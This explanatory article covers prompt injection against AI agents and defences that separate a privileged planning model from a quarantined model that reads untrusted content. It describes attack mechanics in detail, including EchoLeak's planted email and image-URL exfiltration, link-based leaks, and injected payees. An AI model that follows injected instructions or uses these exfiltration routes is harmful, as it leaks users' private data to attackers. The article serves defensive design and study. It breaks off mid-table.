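# Separating privileged decision-making agents from tool-using agents that handle outside content

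## How outside text takes over an agent that can act

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so the text the model writes can send an email, change a file or move money. Most useful agents also read material that neither their user nor their operator wrote, such as incoming mail or web pages. Security researchers call this untrusted content. Anyone who can write any of it can include instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This attack is called prompt injection. One family of defences divides the work between an agent that holds the private data and the authority to act but never reads untrusted content, and a second agent that reads untrusted content but has no authority to act.

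### From text to action

A language model only produces text and executes nothing itself, as *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models. The developer first gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software, the controller, detects the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before it writes anything further. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) notes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that a few dozen lines of Python are enough to watch for a pattern in the model's output, run the matching search and paste the results into the next prompt.

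Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The model writes a request to read the file, and the controller opens it and adds its text to the conversation. The model picks out an amount and an account number from that text and writes a second request, for the payment tool. The controller then sends the money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual cycle as reasoning, action and observation, repeated until the agent finishes the task. A simple controller has no record of why the model asked for a transfer, so if something in the bill led the model to name a different account, the controller would send the money there.

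### One sequence of tokens

Before a model reads a conversation, a template joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and every tool result into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes as input. Special markers show where each kind of text begins and ends. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers distinguish one kind from another, because the model's architecture handles a retrieved email the same way as the user's command. In Anthropic's interface, the developer even returns a tool's result inside a new message with the "user" role, in a block with its own label.

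Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after it. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the comparison is falsely reassuring. A language model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, with no separate channel for data. David C thinks prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection does.

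Developers train models to rank kinds of text, so that a model uses tool results as information but doesn't follow instructions in them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether this ranking holds in four models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The training data was the same ordinary web text wrapped in each of the role markers, so the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. On average, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" no more than 20%. These models seem to identify the speaker mostly by how the text sounds.

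The confusion also predicts how often attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the command registered as least user-like, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered as most user-like. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest systems. In another of the paper's experiments, all but one of the models followed at most 2% of plainly worded injections. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models having memorised familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. How much better training can help is still in dispute, but few people in security consider the matter settled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports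 that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, calls it an unsolved architectural problem, also because of the single token sequence.

### Indirect injection and the confused deputy

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attackers who plant instructions in data that a system is likely to retrieve, rather than typing them into the system directly. They called this indirect prompt injection. The planted text can be hidden from human readers on a web page, or placed in a code repository, an email or an image. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses software to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate for interview.

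Operating systems had a related problem decades earlier. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it using its own permission, which the user lacked. Security engineers took the term "confused deputy" from this story to mean a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties and had no way to keep their authority separate.

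An email agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with its user's authority while strangers write some of the text that influences what it does. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, which both identified the file and authorised writing to it. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can fix this in the model itself. He advises assuming that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do, and putting the limits in ordinary software around the model.

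An attack can do harm through an action that the user requested. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an agent that debugs an application and emails a report to a teammate, as its user asked, but a line planted in a log file causes it to include passwords in the report. They also describe a subtler harm, in which the untrusted content contains no instruction. A paper under review might say that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the reviewing agent then rates it more highly. This violates a condition that an agent can break without making any unauthorised tool call. If J is the agent's decision given a user's request q and data d, then adding irrelevant material δ to the data should not change the decision, so J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

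### How stolen data gets out

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. If an agent can make web requests, injected instructions can direct it to collect private data and send it to the attacker's server. Willison points out that removing the agent's ability to make web requests does not prevent exfiltration. A web address can carry data after the site's name, and whoever runs the site can read the full address in the server's log. An injected instruction can therefore have the model encode a password in a link and show it to the user under a harmless label. The password is sent when the user clicks the link. With an image, no click is needed, because the browser requests the image's address as soon as it displays the answer.

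Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers showed that this combination could leak data between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed nearly all of the leaks quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, but the products still tended to follow planted instructions.

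### EchoLeak, from planted email to leaked data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and placing what it finds in the model's context. Outsiders cannot use Copilot, but they can email an employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack that used such an email and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case from public material, without reproducing the attack.

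The attack began with an email whose instructions seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts let it through. The email was long and repeated the instructions in each of its sections, which covered everyday office topics such as onboarding and leave. This raised the odds that a Copilot search would return some part of it. Nothing happened until the recipient asked Copilot about one of those topics. The search then placed a piece of the email in the model's context beside internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions to take the most sensitive information it could find in that context and write it into the address of an image on the attackers' server.

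Two safeguards could still have prevented that answer from leaking the secret. Copilot stripped external links from its output, but the filter missed links written in a less common way. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. When the browser tried to display the image, the Teams service relayed the request, and the secret appeared in the attackers' log without the employee clicking anything. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it as a source, so nothing in the answer pointed to the email.

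Anything in the model's context could have leaked this way, including earlier chat messages. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and Ravia reports that no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

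Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. The attack needed only Copilot's ability to display an answer, so a designer who wants an agent with no power to act has to count links and images as actions too. Controlling the user's browser is not a sufficient defense either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with access to Gmail. The research agent itself visited the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's company might see no trace of the visit.

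### What the attacker controls

EchoLeak fits the threat model that most research on the problem uses. As Hofer and colleagues describe it, the attacker can write some of the content that the agent will fetch, but controls neither the user's request nor the system prompt, and must wait for the agent to retrieve the planted text. They also assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including the format of its tool calls, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known. Designs that divide the work between agents also rely on the assumption that the attacker cannot alter the controller.

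Some real attacks fall outside these limits. A user may paste a stranger's text into the request, which puts untrusted content where the system expects trusted input. Willison acknowledges this gap in his own design. A malicious tool can also steal data by itself, even if untrusted text never reaches the model. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents, which found that 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

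### How to read the measurements

Much of the evidence on defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from four simulated settings. Each setting has tools, invented data, ordinary user tasks and injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting and plants the attack where the agent will read it during the user task. The first version had 27 injection tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) and other recent work use, has 35 injection tasks and 949 pairs. The examples come from the documentation of Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a later implementation in a public collection of model tests.

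| Setting | User tasks | Injection goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 | Delete a file from the cloud drive |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Post messages from all channels to an outside website |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book a particular hotel |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send a payment that reveals whom the user dined with |
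| All | 97 | 35 | 949 | |

Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report it with and without attacks, since a defence that stops every injection by refusing to work would be worthless. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Fixed code determines both, mostly by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a utility of 69.07% without attacks (67 of 97 tasks) and an attack success rate of 47.69%. In Inspect Evals, the same model's attack success rate was 31.4%. The leaderboard rate corresponds to 300 of 629 pairs, so some of the gap may come from the goals that the newer version added.

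A low attack success rate can mean that the attack was weak. Hofer and colleagues had one language model write and refine injections against another, and reached a 45.2% success rate on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for an older gradient-based method. Their method reached only about 5% against GPT-5. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on ten AgentDojo tasks, the benchmark's stock attack failed against every model tested, but every model acted on other text planted in the same records. A low rate can also mean that the model was not capable enough to do what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them.

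AgentDojo can also overcount successful attacks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) identifies a Slack goal that the benchmark scores as achieved when the agent requests a tool call, even if a security policy then blocks it. One of the travel goals is only to make the agent recommend a certain hotel. A defence that controls actions will let the recommendation through, and the benchmark will record a successful attack.

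## One job and one set of permissions per agent

Designs that divide an agent's work borrow from four older ideas in software engineering. All four recommend splitting a system into parts, but only two are about security.

### Four principles

Separation of concerns, as Dijkstra (1974) described it in *On the role of scientific thought*, is a way of thinking in which a person studies one aspect of a subject at a time while keeping in mind that the others exist. A programmer can ask one day whether a program is correct and on another day whether it is efficient. Dijkstra knew of no other technique for ordering one's thoughts effectively. Separating concerns in this way does not limit what the program can do when it runs.

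The single-responsibility principle applies a similar idea to how code is organized. *The Single Responsibility Principle* (Martin, 2014) holds that a software module should have only one reason to change, and that the reasons for change are the people who request it. Martin's example is code that calculates employees' pay, reports their hours and saves their records. The heads of finance, operations and technology would each request changes to a different function, so the three functions belong in separate modules. A change for finance then can't break the report that operations relies on. Separating the modules makes the code easier to maintain, but all three could still run with full access to the payroll database.

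In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, a principle known as least privilege. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Privilege separation applies least privilege inside a single program. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split a program into one part that keeps its privileges and another that runs without them and handles outside input. Saltzer and Schroeder's similarly named "separation of privilege" is a different rule that requires two keys for one action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single deception is enough.

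### The OpenSSH split

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server program needs the highest privileges on the machine in order to use the machine's secret key, check passwords and open terminals. It also has to process data from anyone who connects, before it knows who they are. One process originally did both, so an error in the code that handled network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine. Provos and colleagues divided the work as follows:

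1. When a connection arrives, the server starts a process called the monitor, which keeps the privileges. The monitor then starts a child process.
2. The child gives up its privileges. It switches to an otherwise unused user account and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files. From then on, the child handles all the data from the network.
3. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request of a numbered type. The monitor has a table of the types it allows at each stage of the login, and it accepts some of them only once. If the child asks for anything else, the monitor shuts down.
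4. To prove the server's identity, the child needs a signature made with the secret key. It sends the monitor the data to sign and gets back the signature, but never the key.
5. To check a password, the child passes it to the monitor, which replies only that the login succeeded or failed.
6. After a successful login, the child hands over its state and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has the rights of the logged-in user and no others.

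An attacker who takes over the child process before login cannot access files and can make only a short list of requests. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws that had let attackers gain full control through OpenSSH, and found that the split would have contained all of them. One was in a compression library written by other developers, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

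After the split, about 68% of OpenSSH's code, including libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues roughly estimate that if errors are spread fairly evenly through the code, about two thirds of new ones would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They changed about 2% of the existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within measurement error. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

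A compromised child can still open network connections or use up the machine's resources. It can also send malformed requests that might trigger an error in the monitor, so Provos and colleagues advise auditing the interface between the two with particular care.

*Twin Agent* (2026) cites this work when it defines strict privilege separation for AI agents. It calls the agent that can act the "privileged agent" and the one that reads untrusted content the "quarantined agent". The comparison with OpenSSH is imperfect because OpenSSH's monitor is fixed code that accepts only certain requests, while a privileged agent is a language model that may follow instructions in any text that reaches it.

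### What counts as one job

An agent with only one job can still have all the access an attacker needs. For example, an agent that answers a company's customer emails reads mail from strangers, looks up customer records and sends replies. An instruction hidden in one email could make it send out someone else's record.

NCC Group, a security company that attacks clients' AI applications to find weaknesses, recommends giving each agent one purpose. It says an agent with several functions should work only on data with the same level of trust. For example, one agent may reasonably change a user's name, date of birth and profile description, but an agent that reads text supplied by the public should not also be able to change those fields. Developers can use the same model for both agents and give each one different tools.

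Dividing tasks between agents does little to limit what they can do if their permissions stay the same. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, and determined who could bring about each one in three coding agents. In one of these, OpenCode, the main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool in "Plan" mode, but it can still run shell commands, which can also edit files. Plan mode therefore allows the same 537 outcomes as the normal "Build" mode, all without approval. Google's Gemini CLI removes shell access in its Plan mode, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

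Adding agents can also leave the original agent's authority intact. In Chen and colleagues' scoring, an agent gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone and 1/2 for one that needs one other participant. When OpenAI's Codex runs in the mode that asks for user approval, its main agent can bring about 318 of 599 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, for an average score of (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. The child agents it starts also score 0.764, so an attacker has more agents to choose from, each with the same powers. Chen and colleagues call this replicating authority rather than separating it. They measured what agents have the power to do, not how often attacks succeed.

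Designers also have to divide the context, the text that each model reads. If two agents with different tools share one conversation, an injection that reaches one reaches both. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar agents. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one context. They also enforced file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, whereas OpenSSH runs the two at different privilege levels.

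In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on three platforms of this kind with five models. Between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the platform and model. Malicious plugins, which run inside the agent's main process with its full privileges, succeeded every time on platforms without extra hardening, with every model. A hardened platform, SeClaw, reduced the overall attack success rate for GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. Part of that reduction came from removing features, including the loader for some plugins, which made the platform somewhat less useful.

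Shared storage can also undo a split. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them. Willison describes a case at the coding-agent company Cline, where one automated workflow used AI to sort incoming issue reports and another published new releases each night. The workflows were separate but shared a cache. An injection in an issue report could plant malicious content in the cache. The release workflow would then load it, exposing the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Cline did not act promptly on a private report of the flaw, and an attacker published an unauthorised version.

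Least privilege is also harder to define for an agent than for an ordinary program, because what the agent needs depends on each request. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file one issue report in a named code repository. The PDFs should supply the numbers but should not affect which repository receives the report. A list of permitted tools cannot express that rule. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that tracks which source supplied each part of an action, and replayed events from existing benchmarks through it. When they treated all sources as one trusted context, the checker let through 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have blocked (94%).

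### Which powers to keep apart

Designers can use Willison's lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out) as a simple test for which powers to separate. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to give one agent all three. He notes that even a single tool can supply all three. For example, GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read issues filed by strangers, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found in those repositories.

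Software can enforce the rule when it assigns permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an example company in which an agent that can read the database is not allowed to send external email or make web requests. If a task appears to need both, the system removes the permission to communicate externally.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers a wider range of harms. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of these properties within one session:

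- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or making a purchase, which can do harm even if no data leaves the system. If an agent needs all three properties, a human must approve its actions, or they must pass some other reliable check. The name comes from a 2019 guideline in *Chromium Docs*, which Willison (2025) quotes. It tells programmers of Google's Chromium browser to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

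Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam with a hidden instruction to forward the contents of the inbox to an attacker. Removing any one property stops the theft. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help with messages from anyone else. It could run in a test environment without the user's real inbox, but it would be of little use there. It could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which interrupts the user.

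An agent can change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where asking for approval is disruptive. A sponsored article in SC Media goes further and argues that the agents practitioners want usually need all three powers. Dividing the work between two agents can keep all three powers available without giving either agent all of them.

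### Attacks with only two of the properties

Meta's original diagram of its rule labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, private or not, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't affect its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers then have to judge correctly which systems are sensitive.

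An injection can still make an agent give its user a false answer, even if the agent can neither change anything nor communicate externally. Meta says its rule does not prevent this, and warns that a user may approve a harmful action without thinking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel knows of research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties present. He still considers the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius", meaning the extent of the damage. Meta likewise presents its rule as a way to make attacks less severe and to supplement least privilege. The objection is therefore right, but it counts against the rules only if someone relies on them to stop every attack.

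### Counting the paths

Suppose a single agent reads untrusted customer emails, uploaded documents and public issue reports. It can also open private customer records and contracts, and it can send data out by email or through a public forum. An instruction in any of the 3 untrusted sources could tell the agent to take data from either of the 2 private stores and send it through either of the 2 outward channels, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible theft paths.

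An agent with u untrusted sources, p private stores and c outward channels has u × p × c paths that lie entirely inside it. For a system with several agents, the total number of such paths is the sum of each agent's u × p × c.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | First agent | Second agent | Paths inside an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 3 × 2 × 2 | none | 12 |
| Two agents with different tasks but the same permissions | 3 × 2 × 2 | 3 × 2 × 2 | 24 |
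| Each agent has only the permissions for its own task | 1 × 1 × 1 | 2 × 1 × 1 | 3 |
| One agent has the sources, the other the stores and channels | 3 × 0 × 0 | 0 × 2 × 2 | 0 |

The 24 paths are the original 12, each now available in two agents. Giving each agent only what its task needs reduces the count to 3, but an attacker needs only one path that works. The count doesn't measure how easy each path is to exploit, so whether any path remains matters more than how many do.

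The split in the last row also addresses Willison's objection. The agent that reads the sources has only property [A], so it can't change anything, sensitive or not. The other agent has [B] and [C] but doesn't read the sources.

The count is reliable only if the list of powers is complete. EchoLeak showed that data can leak out through a displayed image. An agent can also gain a power from another agent. If the deciding agent includes a customer record in a question to the reading agent, the reading agent now has private data. If the reading agent can also request web pages, an attacker could use it to steal the record.

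The 12 routes from source to store to channel still exist, but each now has to cross the link between the two agents. As with OpenSSH's monitor, the designer must defend that link, and a free-text summary could carry an injection across it. *L3M* (2026) describes one strict limit, under which the reading agent can return only one of three fixed words. Each answer then gives the untrusted page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent that acts.

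## The basic split: one model plans, another reads, ordinary code connects them

Willison proposed the best-known version of this split, the Dual LLM (large language model) pattern, in April 2023. He began with rules for any model that reads untrusted content. The model must not be able to take actions that an attacker could abuse. If it might also see private data, it may use only outside services that won't leak the data, and it may not produce outbound links or images. He admitted that these rules seem to exclude most of what people want from an assistant, so he applied them to one model and gave the tools to another.

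### Two models and a controller

The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the task and requests tool calls. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and returns text. It has no tools, so strictly speaking it isn't an agent. Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment", and the design doesn't depend on it resisting prompt injection.

The controller runs the tools, as in any agent, but here it also exchanges messages with the user, calls both models and stores the results. All the untrusted content passes through it, but it copies the text without interpreting it, so it can't follow instructions in an email.

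*Twin Agent* expresses the difference in symbols. An undefended agent chooses an action A = π(T, U, I), where π is the model, T is trusted material, U is untrusted material and I is the history of the task so far. The privileged model chooses A = π(T, ∅, I), where ∅ replaces the untrusted material. This protects it only if the history contains no untrusted material either, so the controller has to keep tool results out of the history.

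### Summarizing an email

Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and assign it to `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to run the quarantined model on the prompt "Summarize this: `$VAR1`".
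5. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the text of the email and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
6. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display "Your latest email, summarized: `$VAR2`".
8. The controller fills in the summary and shows the result to the user.

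| | Privileged model | Quarantined model | Controller | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Reads it | Does not see it | Passes it on | Writes it |
| The names `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` | Uses them | Does not see them | Looks them up | Does not see them |
| The email (value of `$VAR1`) | Does not see it | Reads it | Stores it | Can open it in the mailbox |
| The summary (value of `$VAR2`) | Does not see it | Writes it | Stores it | Reads it |

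Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow the instruction and write a deletion request, but the controller doesn't look for tool requests in that model's output. It stores the request as the value of `$VAR2`, and the user sees a strange summary.

`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are opaque variables, named values that the privileged model can pass on but can't read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the mechanism as a short algorithm. When a tool returns a value v, the software picks an unused name x, stores v in memory under x, and puts x in the conversation in place of v. When the model later requests a tool call with x as an input, the software looks up v and passes it to the tool. The software can also restrict the model's output to variable names that exist.

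### Why the summary must not reach the privileged model

Letting the privileged model read the quarantined model's summary is risky because the email can dictate what the summary contains, including a new injection addressed to the privileged model. *Twin Agent* tested this with GPT-5.2. When a bug report included an instruction to copy a given text into the message to the acting agent, the reading agent did so every time.

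Developers often chain prompts, feeding the output of one into the next. Willison warns that an injection can survive each step, unchanged or modified, so having a second model rewrite the summary doesn't make it safe. The privileged model may request another quarantined call on `$VAR2`, for example to translate the summary, but the result is just as untrusted and has to stay in a variable.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* includes tests of what happens when the rule is relaxed. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, excluding cases the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged. An agent that could only pass variables along carried out none. A third agent, which had a quarantined model but could also open variables and read them itself, carried out 21 with its other security checks turned off.

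Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into categories that the developer fixed in advance, the controller can check that the answer exactly matches one of them and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, such as "urgent" for an advertisement, but can't add anything to it. Later designs extend this exception to other typed replies and to short hints.

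### Tasks that depend on what the text says

A model that can't read the results of its own actions can't adapt to them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

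⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague meets this condition because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request doesn't meet it, because the privileged model needs at least a yes or no on whether there is a request. The exception for fixed categories would allow that answer.

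A request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app is harder, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the general point that the pattern can't solve a task if untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the design prevents the agent from following instructions found in the data.

The loss of utility can be large. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent that could only pass variables completed 47.5% of the workspace tasks and 38.1% of the Slack tasks, compared with 75.0% and 93.3% for the ordinary agent. These figures probably overstate the loss from Willison's full pattern, because this agent had no quarantined model and so couldn't even summarize an email.

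*Twin Agent* includes a more extreme test, in which the quarantined agent could send nothing to the privileged one. The task was to fix bugs described in reports that strangers could write. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. The separated pair fixed no bugs and carried out no attacks, because the agent that could edit the code received no information about the bugs. Opaque variables would probably not have helped much, since a programmer has to understand a bug report to act on it.

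### Bob's address

The pattern also has a security flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan:

1. Find the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document.
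3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send it to that address.

If an attacker can write in the notes, an injection there can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller stores the address in a variable, and the privileged model can't detect the error, so it issues the instruction to send the document. Every step runs as planned, but the document goes to the attacker. Because the notes also supply the document's name, the injection could also make the assistant send a different file.

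Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he hadn't known of this flaw. CaMeL, DeepMind's proposed system, fixes the flaw by recording where each value came from and checking that record before a tool runs.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that the split keeps attackers out of the control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not the data flow (which values go into those actions). They object to building the split permanently into an agent's architecture and instead propose a programming language in which each program specifies when to isolate a conversation.

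How much an attacker can change depends on where each value comes from. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan already contains the boss's address, so an injection in the calendar can change the body of the email but not who receives it.

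An attacker can supply a false value without injecting an instruction. *SPA* (2026) notes that a plan can run exactly as the user intended while an attacker chooses the bank account that receives the transfer. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, considers an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The invoice might contain an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, or it might just name Mallory as the payee. Mallory receives the same payment either way, so the injection gains the attacker nothing more than a false invoice would. The split does prevent injected instructions from adding actions, such as paying Mallory another £1,000 or deleting Bob's email afterwards. To stop payments to a false payee, a company needs a check on payees, such as a list of known suppliers, which would also catch ordinary invoice fraud.

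### Private data in the quarantined model

Leaks can also happen when the recipient is correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a plan that reads the user's private notes and an email from an attacker, asks the quarantined model to write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, so the plan sends them to the attacker even though that model never calls a tool.

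Dongol's test for a leak compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is insecure if an attacker can learn something from it that no email could make the reference agent reveal. The plain Dual LLM pattern fails this test on this plan, but the result doesn't show that every plan leaks. Dongol checked the result in Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

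In this example, a legitimate reply uses only the email, so leaving the notes out of the quarantined model's prompt would have prevented the leak without affecting the reply. Other tasks need both the email and the user's private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to answer an email with information the sender wants, taken from the user's recent mail. They warn that a manipulated draft could hide sensitive data in invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve it. The draft could also carry a new injection to the recipient.

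### Willison's own doubts

Willison called his solution "pretty bad" in the post that introduced it. He expected it to make assistants more complex to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity worried him more, because it is also a security problem. With each new feature, a programmer could mistakenly pass untrusted text to the privileged model, and one such mistake could make all the other precautions useless.

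He also worried about the user, who reads what the quarantined model writes. An injection could make that model encode everything in its prompt as a string of letters and digits, then tell the user to paste the string into a certain website to see a funny picture of a monkey. The controller would display this message as the summary. Blocking links and images wouldn't prevent the leak, because the user pastes the data into the website themselves.

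Willison generally distrusts using AI to detect attacks, since nobody can predict every form an attack might take. He thought using a model to warn users about suspicious requests to copy and paste might be an exception. The model could be overcautious because an unnecessary warning does little harm.

The split may also improve privacy. As Willison reports from the CaMeL paper, extracting information is probably easier than planning, so a smaller model could do the reading, perhaps on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the user's requests but not their email.

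### Six ways to isolate untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the Dual LLM pattern as one of six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What it isolates | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
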